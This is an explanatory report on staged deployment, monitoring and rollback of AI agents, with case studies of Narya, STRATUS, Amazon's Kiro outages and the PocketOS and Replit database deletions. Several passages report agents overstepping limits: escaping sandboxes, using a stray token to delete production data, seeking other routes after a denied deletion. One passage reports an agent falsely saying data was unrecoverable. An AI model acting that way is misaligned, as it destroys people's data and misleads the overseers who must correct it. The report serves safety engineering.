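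Two weeks is long enough to find frequent faults. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) notes that the wait gives human researchers time to examine the new model, and that models cleared for internal use can meanwhile do safety and security work. That work amounts to a small trial in which staff could see whether the model invents results or uses access that nobody gave it. They can also test for such behaviour directly. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports on more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed-off environment for testing. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1 per cent of them, against 39 per cent for Mythos 5, a rate high enough that staff would notice it quickly.

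Waiting is less likely to reveal rare faults, and it can't reveal faults that appear only in capabilities research, because the model does none of that work during the wait. To look for those faults, Anthropic would have to give the model realistic copies of the work and discard the results. But the model might behave differently if it suspected a test, and Mythos 5.2 and its sibling Fable 5.2 said they suspected one more often than any other recent Claude model.

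Some failures also take a long time to become known. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists several from 2026. Google disclosed in September that its Gemini model had broken into three companies in May during a security test, although Google may have known earlier. Anthropic learned that Claude had hacked three organisations only by reviewing 141,000 test runs.

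As reported, the rule sets a waiting period but no result that the model must achieve by the end of it, so it is not a stage gate. Amodei's proposed legislation goes further by letting a government agency extend the wait. The forecaster Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project thinks even the short version would matter if Anthropic kept to it as AI took over more of the research. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) estimates, with wide uncertainty, that it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Lifland also sees value in practising the technique.

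Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic decides which work counts as safety research, and that Amodei's essay does not commit anyone to checking the 14 days or logging which jobs used the new model. This is a good objection because the same experiment can often serve both safety and capabilities. Anthropic has already agreed to let METR assess its safety practices, so it could keep such logs and give them to METR.

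## Agents that repair cloud services

Attackers had little reason to target the pilot of Claude in Chrome, so ordinary use taught Anthropic little about them. By contrast, an agent that repairs cloud services has a steady supply of cases, because some machine in a large data centre is always failing. Within weeks, its operators can compare hundreds of its decisions with those of engineers. This is partly why cloud operations has the most detailed procedures for expanding an agent's authority in stages and for withdrawing it.

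A cloud provider rents out virtual machines, simulated computers that share a physical server. When a server fails, engineers first try to get customers running again, which they call mitigation, and look for the cause later. They may restart the server, move its virtual machines elsewhere or restore an earlier version of a program. *Deoxys* (2024), which deals with the choice between such actions, notes that finding the root cause can take hours or days. Engineers therefore usually have to choose a mitigation without knowing what is wrong.

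A mitigation can also relieve the symptoms of a fault without removing it. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) describes a new release of a payment program that gradually fills its memory. A restart speeds payments up for a while, but only going back to the earlier release removes the fault.

### From replay to unattended repair

Zhao and colleagues recommend starting with a task that is frequent, reversible and easy to check automatically. The agent then goes through the usual five steps, from an offline test to wider authority.

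The offline test replays past incidents. The agent diagnoses each one from its records, and the organisation compares the diagnosis with what engineers eventually established. The organisation should also run simple rules on the same incidents, in case they do just as well. Scoring only the final answer overstates the agent's ability. On OpenRCA 2.0, a benchmark that Zhao and colleagues cite, 76.0 per cent of answers named the right service, but only 20.7 per cent identified the complete set of root causes. A replay also cannot give the agent measurements that nobody took at the time, or test it on incidents that nobody noticed.

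In shadow mode, the agent's credentials let it read live alerts, logs and measurements but change nothing. It should record its choice before the engineer acts, so that it cannot copy the engineer's. *Governed Capability Evolution* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) used a similar stage for software upgrades on simulated robots. This stage revealed 40 per cent of upgrade regressions that sandbox testing alone had missed.

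Shadow mode shows what the agent would decide, but not how the system would respond to its actions. If the agent proposes restarting a server and the engineer moves the virtual machines instead, nobody learns whether the restart would have worked. Everything the agent sees next also follows from the engineer's choice, so shadow mode tests the first step of a long repair much better than the later ones.

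In the next stage, the agent can make changes, but only after a person approves each one. With each request, the agent shows a preview of the change's effects. Some cloud software can simulate a command without carrying it out, which makes the preview more reliable. The organisation also writes down what must be true before and after each type of action. Before a restart, for example, another server must be running the same service, and five minutes afterwards the restarted server must be answering customers' requests. If it isn't, the change is rolled back. A message that the command succeeded is not enough, because a server can restart and still not work.

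If the canary release that follows goes well, the agent moves to a bounded loop. In this stage it detects, investigates and repairs failures by itself, but only with reversible actions that people have approved in advance. Engineers handle the exceptions and keep a switch that turns the agent off.

Few language-model agents have got that far in published tests. Of the 22 systems that Zhao and colleagues audited, 14 only gave advice or analysis, six could investigate but not change anything, and two could make changes without asking. No system was tested at the supervised stage. Neither of the two that could act without asking had been compared with existing practice in production to see whether services recovered faster or suffered new damage.

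### Four states for a new version

A change to an agent's prompt, memory or tools can alter its behavior as much as a new model can. Lonkar (2026), in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, proposes that each new version pass through four states:

1. **Candidate.** The developers freeze the new version, so that nobody, including the agent, can alter it during testing.
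2. **Audit-passed.** The version has done well enough on fresh cases and met every mandatory requirement, such as limits on its permissions. A high score cannot make up for breaking one.
3. **Canary.** The version handles a limited amount of real work.
4. **Committed.** It has met the canary's criteria and replaces the old version.

A version that fails the audit does not advance to the next stage. If a version fails as a canary, the operators contain it and restore the old one.

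The audit checks whether each update improves on the current version and also compares its important skills with those of a fixed reference version. Without the fixed reference, if each update could be one point worse than the last, ten updates could all pass and together lower the score by ten points. The grader also needs checking. Lonkar simulated an automatic grader that overrated candidates by 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. In 2,997 of 3,000 simulated campaigns, each with ten candidates, at least one harmful change passed. Correcting the grader's scores against a more trusted grader reduced the number of such campaigns to zero, but with 5,000 cases per test the corrected procedure also rejected about a third of the good changes. Lonkar has not tried the procedure on a real agent.

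Besides limiting the canary's share of cases, Lonkar suggests limiting which customers, tools and data the agent can reach, how many tool calls it makes, and how long it runs. The operators should set the stopping rule in advance, because if they keep checking the results and stop when the numbers look good, they will eventually mistake a lucky week for success.

Someone must also have explicit authority to stop the canary, and this should be a named person on duty who can act without asking a manager first. The record should show which version ran, when, on how many cases, what it did, what alarms it raised and why anyone rolled it back. Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026), in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, recommend logging every reasoning step, tool call and result, because many failures do not show in the final output. For example, the output may show that an agent restarted the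 right server, but not that it nearly restarted the wrong one first.

### What rollback leaves behind

Rolling back an agent's configuration restores its earlier prompt, model, tools and settings, but it does not undo changes the agent has already made, such as shutting down a service. *L3M* (2026) describes a software framework that can restore an agent's own state, but notes that others may already have seen the effects of some actions.

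Reversing the outside effects requires a list of them. *Tracking State Footprints* (2026) proposes attaching an identifier to each task and recording every system it touches. To cancel the task, the controlling software would restore a saved copy where one exists and otherwise take a compensating action. This gets harder when several agents work at once. For example, if one agent raises the number of servers for a website from 10 to 12 and another then raises it to 15, restoring the copy saved before the first change would return the number to 10 and also undo the second agent's work.

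Rollback can also fail. In Qin and colleagues' robot simulations, it succeeded in 79.8 per cent of the cases where behaviour drifted after an upgrade. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey, finds that researchers study rollback as a mechanism but almost never measure how well it works. *UndoBench* (2026) is an attempt to measure this, using 36 workflows and 36 faults that interrupt the agent partway through. It scores recovery separately from ordinary competence, because an agent that does a task well when uninterrupted may still recover badly from a fault. An organisation should rehearse its own rollback before the canary starts, so that it can find problems before it has to rely on it.

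### Narya, 2019 to 2020

The best evidence from production comes from Narya, a system that predates today's language-model agents. Microsoft began running it on Azure, its cloud service, in June 2019. Levy, Yao and colleagues (2020) explain in *Predictive and Adaptive Failure Mitigation to Avert Production Cloud VM Interruptions* how Narya predicted which servers were about to fail and acted beforehand. It caught about half of the failures. About 79 per cent of its warnings were correct, but the rest were false alarms, so any drastic response would have disturbed many healthy servers.

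Narya could choose only from a short list of actions. It could steer new virtual machines away from a suspect server or block them entirely. It could also move running virtual machines to another server with a brief pause, restart the server's operating system while preserving the virtual machines on it, or take the server offline for diagnosis. Engineers combined these actions into a few set plans, and Narya could not invent its own. Doing nothing was also an option, so that Microsoft could tell whether acting helped.

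Narya compared the plans by running experiments on live servers. For each type of warning, it divided the servers at random among the plans and counted how often customers' virtual machines were interrupted. Each server stayed in the same group throughout an experiment, because repeated warnings about it probably had the same cause. Counting started when Narya made its decision rather than when the action began, so that the count included any failures that happened while a slow plan was still starting.

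Narya needed to monitor each server for 10 to 30 days, and the experiments that produced a clear result took a median of 29.5 days. Some experiments later used a bandit algorithm, which shifts cases towards the plan that seems to work best while still trying the others. Microsoft set minimum and maximum shares for each plan and capped how many servers Narya could block in one cluster. In simulations of one experiment without limits on the bandit, it settled on a single plan 27 per cent of the time, and in about a fifth of those cases it chose the worst one.

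In March 2020 Narya reduced interruptions by an estimated 26 per cent compared with Microsoft's previous fixed procedure, which engineers had been tuning for years. Always choosing the best available plan would have reduced them by 35 per cent. The figures cover only interruptions from the hardware failures that Narya targeted, but random assignment makes them much stronger evidence than a before-and-after comparison.

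Shadow mode is not enough because a decision can look reasonable there even when the action would fail on a live server. In one experiment, Narya tried restarting the operating system on 51 live servers in response to a disk error, after restarts had done well in a few offline tests. It never worked, because the servers failed checks that had to pass before the restart.

The experiments also put customers at risk. Microsoft's analysis of the same disk-error warning found that 85 per cent of the affected servers failed within a week. In an earlier experiment, from July to December 2019, Narya still left some of these servers alone for comparison. The benefit of acting was not obvious at first, because many virtual machines could not be moved in time, but customers in the comparison group were exposed to the risk of server failure while Microsoft tested whether acting helped.

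In 2024 Microsoft deployed a broader system that builds on Narya and other earlier projects. Microsoft's *Azure’s shift-left solution for preventing workload downtime* reports that it reduced reboots by at least a further 36 per cent.

### STRATUS and its undo agent

Narya's menu of repairs was safe partly because it was short. *STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025), a research system from the University of Illinois, Tsinghua University and IBM, instead lets language models compose their own repairs. It divides the work among four agents: one detects failures, one diagnoses them, one carries out repairs, and an undo agent reverses any repair that has made things worse.

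Chen and colleagues measure the state of the cloud system with a severity score,

μ = w₁A + w₂V + w₃L,

where A is the number of alerts, V the number of broken service commitments and L the number of unhealthy servers. The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ are positive numbers that say how much each matters, and a complete crash counts as infinitely severe. Before each repair, STRATUS saves the state of the system. It then runs up to 20 commands and measures severity again. If the score is no higher than before, the repair stands. Otherwise the undo agent works backwards through the list of changes and restores the saved state.

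In one example, a repair raises severity from 12 to 18 while servers are out of use and then lowers it to 9, so STRATUS keeps the repair. In another, a faulty software update raises severity from 15 to 24 and then to 30, and the undo agent returns it to 15.

Chen and colleagues prove that a repair never leaves severity above its starting level if only one agent makes changes at a time and undo restores the earlier state exactly. To help meet the second condition, STRATUS rejects commands it cannot undo or replaces them with safer ones. For example, it moves a file to backup storage instead of deleting it. Such restrictions can make an agent less useful. In *POLAR*, Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026) tried a filter that blocked customer-service agents from taking actions that could not be adequately undone, and the stronger agents often did worse at their tasks.

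The proof covers less than it seems to because it treats the steps inside a repair as hidden, when they are hidden only from the other agents. Customers can still be affected during those steps, for example if a payment fails while severity is at 30. The score also leaves out damage that triggers no alert, such as a wrong balance in a database. A repair that causes a slow memory leak could pass the check and fail the next day.

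Undo did, however, make repairs much more likely to succeed. Using GPT-4o, STRATUS fixed 9 of 13 simulated failures on the AIOpsLab benchmark, compared with 6 for the next best system. With only one attempt per failure, it fixed 2. When it could retry but not undo, it fixed 3, because each failed attempt left the service in a worse state for the next one. Most of its success therefore came from being able to return to a known state and try something else. Because of the retries, STRATUS took an average of about 13 and a half minutes per problem, compared with under four for the next best system.

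On a second benchmark, ITBench, STRATUS fixed 9 of 18 failures. Eight of the problems were easier because the artificial fault disappeared when the affected program restarted, and STRATUS restarted the failing programs one by one. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this may not work on real faults such as a wrong setting or broken hardware. Newer models would probably solve more of the benchmark's problems, but a restart would still clear the fault in those eight.

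### Restarting failed servers

Suppose a company has 40 server failures a day. Its engineers try a restart where that seems safe, and 80 per cent of all failed servers recover without further repair and are still healthy ten days later. The company wants an agent to do the restarts because an agent can respond within a minute, even at night. The company first replays 1,000 old failures, then applies the rules below. All the numbers are invented, but the ten-day wait and the 10 per cent share resemble Narya's settings.

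| Stage | Promote | Hold for another round | Send back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow mode: 1,200 failures in 30 days | Engineers accept at least 1,140 choices, and none is dangerous | They accept 1,080 to 1,139, and none is dangerous | Fewer than 1,080, or any dangerous choice: back to replay |
| Supervised: 200 proposed restarts | Engineers reject no more than 4 | They reject 5 to 12 | More than 12, or any loss of data: back to shadow mode |
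| Canary: 10 per cent of failures, or 120 in 30 days | At least 96 servers healthy after ten days | 85 to 95 healthy | Fewer than 85, or any broken safety limit: back to shadow mode |

Restarting a server that holds the only current copy of a customer's data would be a dangerous choice. The engineers who grade the choices in shadow mode should not know whether each one came from the agent or a colleague.

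In the canary, the company assigns failures to the agent at random and counts all 120, including any that the agent passes to an engineer. Otherwise the agent could improve its score by taking only easy failures. An agent exactly as good as the engineers will reach 96 only slightly more than half the time, so the middle column prevents demotion for ordinary bad luck.

A careful agent can have the same success rate as one that restarts everything, as STRATUS did on ITBench, so the company also needs limits that the agent cannot override. The agent's credentials let it restart only one server at a time, no more than eight a day, and never one with the only copy of anything. If a faulty sensor reports 300 failures at once, the agent reaches its limit after eight restarts and calls the engineer on duty, who can also turn the agent off at any time. Microsoft had a similar problem with Narya when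 outdated rules wrongly flagged many servers in a short period, and it used rate limits and a separate alarm to contain the effects.

The canary is also the company's first chance to see the side effects of unsupervised restarts. While one server restarts, others take over its work, and they may slow down or fail under the extra load. The supervised stage would reveal some of these effects, but an engineer who notices that the other servers are busy will probably delay the restart, which hides the problem.

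If the agent passes, it takes over 90 per cent of failures in a bounded loop. Its promotion should remain provisional, and Zhao and colleagues advise withdrawing authority when the evidence, the tools or the operating conditions change materially. If unsupported actions increase or the monitoring coverage changes, the agent should return to shadow mode until it has passed replay and canary again. Changes in monitoring are easy to miss. Microsoft once changed the format of several important signals, but Narya's engineers did not adapt Narya to the new format, and only a separate monitoring system caught the mistake.

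Demoting an agent does not necessarily mean it has become worse. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a framework from ExxonMobil, assesses what an agent can do separately from what it may do. Managers can then reduce its authority without reassessing its abilities. If the company buys a new type of server, the agent may be as capable as before, but it earned its record on the old type. It should return to shadow mode for the new servers and can keep restarting the old ones.

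This works only if someone can take over from the agent. The company leaves the remaining 10 per cent of failures, chosen at random, to its engineers. This gives the company a current standard for judging the agent and keeps the engineers in practice in case they have to handle all 40.

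## Amazon's outages and the approval rules that followed

An agent that can restart only one server at a time cannot do much damage before someone stops it. Single changes had much wider effects in two sets of outages at Amazon, one at its cloud business in December 2025 and the other on its shopping site in March 2026. Amazon and the *Financial Times* disagree about how much AI was to blame, but even by Amazon's account, its access controls and systems let ordinary mistakes do more damage than they should have.

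Amazon then required a second person's approval for more changes. By June, one of its senior security engineers was arguing that people who repeatedly approve agents' actions soon do it badly.

### The December interruption

In December, Cost Explorer, an Amazon Web Services (AWS) tool that shows customers their cloud spending, went down after engineers let Amazon's AI coding agent, Kiro, make changes to a live system. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* relays a *Financial Times* report based on four people familiar with the matter. According to that report, Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and the outage lasted 13 hours.

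An environment is the set of servers, databases and settings that a program runs on. Deleting and rebuilding one is often sensible on a developer's test copy, because it clears out old errors and nobody else is using it. Doing the same in production, the live system that customers use, takes the service down until the rebuild finishes. Quinn (2026), in *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)*, says the action was a teardown and replacement in CloudFormation, the AWS tool that builds environments from a written description.

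Amazon published a rebuttal on 20 February 2026. The two accounts differ as follows.

| | *Financial Times* | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Kiro chose to delete and recreate the environment | A misconfigured role, meaning a bundle of permissions, gave an engineer more access than expected |
| Part played by AI | Central | A coincidence, since any tool or manual action could have done the same |
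| Extent | 13 hours, mainly in China | One service in one of 39 regions, with no customer inquiries |
| Other incidents | At least one more in recent months | No second event affected AWS |

The first row is less contradictory than it looks. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* notes that Amazon neither confirmed nor denied the deletion. The misconfigured role would explain how the deletion was possible, and Kiro's choice would explain why it happened. Amazon is right that a person with the same role could have run the same command. But to call the agent's involvement a coincidence, Amazon would need to show that engineers choose to delete live environments about as often as Kiro does, and it hasn't.

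The argument over extent is partly about what to count. Quinn, who advises companies on their AWS bills, objects that "one of 39 regions" understates the outage, because it took down Cost Explorer for all of AWS's mainland China partition. Techzine's *Amazon calls engineers together after AI-related outages* links the second incident to another Amazon coding tool, Q Developer. PC Gamer's *Amazon owns up to needing more human oversight over AI code* reports that this incident apparently affected nothing customers would see. If so, employees could count it as a disruption while Amazon denied that it had affected AWS.

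Kiro already had an approval gate. Amazon told reporters that, by default, the tool asks for authorisation before taking any action. It is unclear whether the engineer approved a request to delete the environment or never received one, but either way no second person had to approve the deletion.

### The shopping site in March

On 2 March 2026 Amazon's checkout began showing wrong delivery times. The fault caused about 1.6 million errors and 120,000 lost orders worldwide, according to internal documents summarised in Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages*. Three days later, shoppers could not check out, see prices or open their accounts for about six hours, and Amazon reportedly lost 6.3 million orders. *‘Proceed with caution’* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that Amazon attributed this outage to "a software code deployment".

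These were the worst of a series of outages. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop as its retail website* (Roytburg, 2026) reports four high-severity incidents in a single week. Dave Treadwell, the senior vice-president in charge of the retail site's infrastructure, reviewed them at a regular weekly meeting on 10 March.

The second dispute was over a briefing document for that meeting. The original version described a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius" and listed changes made with generative AI among the causes. It also described new uses of generative AI for which Amazon had not fully established safeguards. Someone removed the reference to AI before the meeting. CNBC and the *Financial Times* saw the document, according to Fortune (2026).

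Amazon answered on 11 March that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. In that one case, an engineer followed bad advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. In the current version of its statement, Amazon blames an "AI tool", but in the version Roytburg quoted it blamed an "agent", so it is hard to tell how much the system could do by itself. Amazon also did not say which incident involved the tool, which matters because about fifty times as many orders were lost in the 5 March outage as in the one on 2 March.

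Both sides could be right about the numbers. The document described a trend going back to the third quarter of 2025, whereas Amazon's correction covers outages over about a week. "AI-written code" is also a narrow category. It may exclude incidents in which an agent deleted an environment or a chatbot gave an engineer bad advice, since neither need have written any of the software involved. The deletion from the document proves little, since an editor might have been correcting an error or removing something embarrassing. The safest reading is that AI contributed to some of Amazon's incidents over those months, but nobody outside the company can say how many.

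### How one change reached everyone

In its correction, Amazon admitted that its systems let a user error have a broader impact than they should have, which would matter even if no AI had been involved. In December, too, one engineer's role had permissions broad enough for a single operation to remove a whole service. AWS had also suffered a 15-hour outage in October 2025, which Amazon blamed on a bug in its automation software, so ordinary software with enough reach can evidently cause widespread failures too.

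The March figures give a rough idea of how many orders a smaller first step or a quicker stop would have saved. Amazon lost 6.3 million orders in six hours, or 17,500 a minute if the losses were spread evenly. If it had stopped the faulty change after five minutes, it would have lost about 87,500. If the change had gone to 1 per cent of shoppers first, as in a canary release, Amazon would have lost 63,000 over the full six hours. Doing both would have cut the loss to 875. Some faults appear only under full load, so a canary release might have missed this one, but the size of the loss suggests that either there was no small first stage or it did not catch the fault.

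Agents make broad access more dangerous because they often inherit it. The easiest way to set up an agent is to let it use the credentials of the person who started it. Companies give experienced engineers broad permissions because they trust their judgment about when not to use them. An engineer may have been able to delete a production environment for years without ever considering it. An agent with that engineer's credentials can delete it too, without the same experience and without anyone having to decide that it should be able to.

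Amazon now warns against this. In November 2026, AWS chief executive Matt Garman wrote that an agent should have at most the permissions of its human operator, and often far fewer, according to Hindustan Times' *Amazon AWS CEO Matt Garman says better engineering, not a ‘kill switch’*. The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing because humans stop paying attention* describes how the company tries to do this. Each agent has its own identity, so the logs distinguish an engineer's own actions from those an agent took on the engineer's behalf. Amazon limits what each agent may ever do, adds a narrower policy for the current task, and bans some destructive actions outright.

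Under plain inheritance, the agent may take any action in E, the set of actions open to the engineer. With the extra limits it may take only those in

E ∩ A ∩ T,

the actions that are also within the agent's own maximum, A, and the task's policy, T, less any that Amazon bans. Suppose an engineer can read, edit, restart and delete every billing service in every region. If the agent's maximum excludes deletion and its task is to correct one report in one region, it can edit that report and very little else. A mistake in the engineer's role, like the one in December, would then matter much less, because the other two limits would still hold.

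These limits have to cover every route to the same damage. Eric Brandwine, a vice-president at Amazon Security, describes agents that fixate on deleting and recreating a database when asked to upgrade it, much as Kiro reportedly did. Telling the agent that it lacks permission does not help, he says, because it looks for another way to do the same thing, such as changing a setting that causes other software to replace the database. Amazon gets much better results by explaining that the deletion would disrupt production and telling the agent not to cause such disruption. Brandwine gave no figures, and although such explanations are useful alongside hard limits, they are a poor substitute for them.

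### Peer review and the 90-day reset

After the December interruption, Amazon made peer review mandatory for production access, so a second engineer now has to agree before someone can reach the live system. It also added other safeguards, which it did not list. Kyler Middleton, an engineer at the healthcare technology company Veradigm, told TechTarget that nobody should have had that much access without peer review, whether or not AI was involved.

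Amazon responded more broadly in March, imposing a 90-day "code safety reset" on about 335 "Tier-1" systems, the ones that directly affect shoppers, such as ordering and payments. Two people had to review a change before an engineer could deploy it. Engineers also had to document their changes in an internal tool and follow automated checks based on Amazon's central reliability rules. Treadwell called this "controlled friction" and intended it as a temporary measure while the company built longer-term safeguards.

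Some outlets, including Techzine and PC Gamer, reported a different rule, under which junior and mid-level engineers needed a senior engineer's approval for any change made with AI. Amazon says it introduced no such rule. Its denial is consistent with the reset, which applied to changes to critical systems whether or not engineers had used AI. The reset seems better designed, because a rule for AI-assisted changes would depend on engineers admitting that they had used AI and would have missed the outages that Amazon says had nothing to do with AI.

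Of the three measures, review gives someone a chance to notice that a change is a bad idea, a written record helps engineers find and reverse it quickly, and automated checks apply the same standard to every change. None of them limits a change's reach, so a bad change that gets past them can still affect every shopper at once. A reviewer who relied on the same outdated wiki would also be unlikely to catch an error that came from it.

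If the reset began with the meeting on 10 March, it ended around 8 June. Amazon does not appear to have said whether outages fell, or whether it let the rules lapse, extended them or made some permanent. That is a pity, because the reset was close to an experiment on hundreds of important systems.

A fall in outages after the reset would have been weak evidence that it worked. Suppose that Amazon's shopping site averages one high-severity incident a week and that incidents occur independently. The chance of four or more in a given week is about 1.9 per cent, so the chance of at least one such week in a year is about 63 per cent. The weeks that followed would usually be quieter even if Amazon changed nothing. To learn whether the reset worked, Amazon would have had to apply it to some of the 335 systems first and compare them with the rest.

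### Slower work and tired approvers

Amazon accepts the delay mainly because of the size of the losses. For a rough comparison, suppose that engineers make ten changes a week to each of the 335 systems and that two reviewers spend 20 minutes each on every change. The reviews would take about 2,230 hours a week, the full working time of 56 engineers, and at $100 an hour would cost about $2.9 million over 90 days. If Amazon makes a dollar on each order and half the shoppers affected on 5 March never came back to buy, that outage cost it $3.15 million. On these invented figures, preventing one such outage would cover the cost of the reviews.

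The sum leaves out the harm caused by delays, which could easily be larger. Improvements and repairs both reach customers later. If a company requires two approvals for every change, some outages will last longer while engineers look for a second reviewer. If it allows exceptions for emergencies, people in a hurry will be tempted to use them for other changes.

Amazon was also asking for more reviewing from fewer people, having laid off about 30,000 employees since October 2025. PC Gamer, quoting the *Financial Times*, reports that one longstanding employee called the daily workload "untenable". Quinn makes the same objection to the peer reviews introduced after December. Reviewers with long queues have an obvious reason to skim, but Amazon disputes that the layoffs caused more disruptions, and no published evidence settles the question.

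Brandwine thinks that even reviewers with time to spare will get worse at approving agents' actions if they have to do it repeatedly. They do a good job at first, then an acceptable one, and "pretty quickly they'll be doing a poor job". Brandwine compares them to nurses, who respond to every alarm on their first day but become less attentive after weeks of false ones and eventually miss a real emergency. Safety researchers call the wider pattern normalisation of deviance, in which people take a shortcut, nothing terrible happens, and the shortcut becomes the usual practice.

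This is one experienced person's judgement, with no error rates behind it. A survey of 1,100 developers, cited by TechTarget, lends it some support. Although 96 per cent did not trust AI-generated code to work correctly, only 48 per cent always checked it before committing it. SonarSource, which ran the survey, sells a code-checking tool and so has an interest in the result. The figures also support both sides, since they suggest that many people will skip a check unless a rule requires it, but also that they might do it carelessly if one did.

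A second reviewer helps less than one might hope. If each reviewer misses a fifth of dangerous changes and the two work independently, both will miss only 4 per cent. If the second simply trusts the first, they will still miss 20 per cent, and the review will take longer. Amazon could find out which case is closer to the truth by putting harmless but plainly wrong changes in the review queue and counting how many are approved.

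The objection is much stronger against approving an agent's individual actions than against reviewing its finished work. An agent might ask for permission hundreds of times during one job, and almost every request will be harmless. A finished change to the payment system matters more, and its reviewer can read all of it. AWS still advises customers to require a person's approval before agent-written code reaches production, together with automatic security checks and isolated environments for the agent to work in. For the many smaller actions, AWS recommends fixed limits enforced from outside the agent, which do not depend on a person staying attentive. This advice answers Brandwine's complaint fairly well, provided that the company keeps the number of approvals low.

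Targets can undo that. Before the December outage became public, Amazon's leaders had set a goal for 80 per cent of developers to use its AI tools each week. Lukasz Olejnik, a security researcher at King's College London, told Rogelberg that the danger was "speed for its own sake", not deploying AI as such. Amazon's senior engineers have since partly agreed. In an October memo, published by Terkowitz (2026) in *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer*, they call measures such as AI use and the number of code changes deeply flawed and warn against making them targets. They also maintain that these measures correlate well with useful results, and they urge engineers who have not adopted AI to do so as soon as possible.

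Amazon's alternative to constant approval is to hold whoever deploys an agent responsible for what it does, even if they did not approve each step. This gives engineers a reason to choose narrow permissions, but only if they control those permissions. In December, by Amazon's account, the engineer had more access than anyone expected. Whoever configured the engineer's role, and whoever allowed a single role such broad access, contributed at least as much to the outage as the person who started Kiro.

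## The deleted PocketOS database and what can be undone

In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms to manage their bookings, payments and vehicles. As at Amazon, the permissions involved were far broader than the job required. For two days the founder had reason to think three months of data were permanently lost. Then the hosting company restored the data from copies it still held.

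### Nine seconds

On Friday 24 April the agent was doing a routine job in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing. It was running on Claude Opus 4.6 inside Cursor, a coding tool. The founder, Jer Crane, described what happened next in a post (Crane, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*). The agent ran into a credential error and tried to fix it by deleting a volume, the virtual disk that holds a database. To do that it needed an access token, which works like a password for programs, and it found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it also allowed every other operation, including deletion, in the company's account at Railway, its cloud provider. The agent sent a single command, which deleted the production data in nine seconds.

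The backups seemed to be gone too, because Railway stored a volume's backups in the volume itself. The newest other copy PocketOS could find was three months old.

On Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect their rental cars, and the firms had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. Firms that had signed up within the past three months were missing from the restored database, but the payment system kept billing them. When Crane published the post, more than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the data.

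Railway recovered the data on Sunday. *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) reports that its chief executive, Jake Cooper, said the recovery took 30 minutes once he and Crane were in touch. The 30 hours of disruption given in most accounts therefore cover only the time up to Crane's post, and the disruption lasted somewhat longer. *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) describes the recovery as apparently complete.

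When Crane asked the agent to explain itself, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment, and it listed the safety rules it had broken. Crane calls this a confession, but it is poor evidence of why the agent acted, since a language model will produce a plausible explanation for almost any mistake. The reply does suggest that the rules were in the agent's instructions and did not stop it. Crane concludes, much as AWS does, that the real limits have to be outside the agent, in this case in what the provider's tokens and commands allow.

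Crane says that every Railway token gives full control. Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, replies for Railway that customers could already restrict a token to one project or environment, but concedes that the set-up process did not make this choice obvious. That restriction might not have helped, because PocketOS presumably managed domains for its live service, and a token restricted to the live environment could still have deleted the live database. The token needed a limit on the type of action, such as "domains only".

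### The agent that said the data was gone

Nine months earlier, in July 2025, another agent had deleted a live database and then wrongly told its user that it could not be restored. The user was Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software companies. He was trying out the coding agent of Replit, a platform where people build software by describing what they want. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent wiped records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies during a freeze meant to prevent any changes to live systems.

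When Lemkin asked Replit's agent about rollback, it replied that this was impossible and that it had destroyed every version of the database, according to his posts reproduced by LatestLY. But the rollback worked. The agent's answer also contradicted the documentation, which The Stack quotes as stating that a rollback includes database changes.

A false report of this kind can do more damage than the deletion, because someone who believes the data is lost may overwrite the surviving copy or let the recovery period run out. Lemkin told Fortune that he would now challenge such a statement from an AI. The same caution applies to dashboards. Abdelwahab writes that the PocketOS agent's command made the backups look unavailable on Railway's screens, although Railway could still recover the data.

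People can also be too optimistic. Antipov (2026) reports in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* that in July 2026 Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for a test one and destroyed it, and that backups restored only part of the data.

Replit responded by automatically separating development databases from live ones, improving its rollback and working on a mode in which the agent can plan but not act. Separation is sensible, but PocketOS already had a separate staging environment, and the agent got out of it using an unsecured token it found.

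### Delayed deletion

Railway's main response was to delay deletions. With a delayed or "soft" delete, the data disappears from view at once, but the provider keeps it for a fixed period in case the customer wants it back. Railway already kept volumes for 48 hours when someone deleted them through its dashboard, but deletion commands sent by programs took effect immediately. Railway extended the 48-hour delay to those commands, according to its *Changelog #0288* (2026), dated 1 May. Abdelwahab adds that Railway now delays the deletion of backups as well.

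Railway already knew that deletion by program was immediate and permanent. It had documented this, and an employee repeated it in the support thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026) to a customer who had lost a database on 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion. The software company Atlassian had a similar failure in April 2022, with no AI involved. Atlassian reported that a script containing the wrong identifiers deleted 883 customer sites in 23 minutes, and the first lesson in its review was that soft deletes should be universal.

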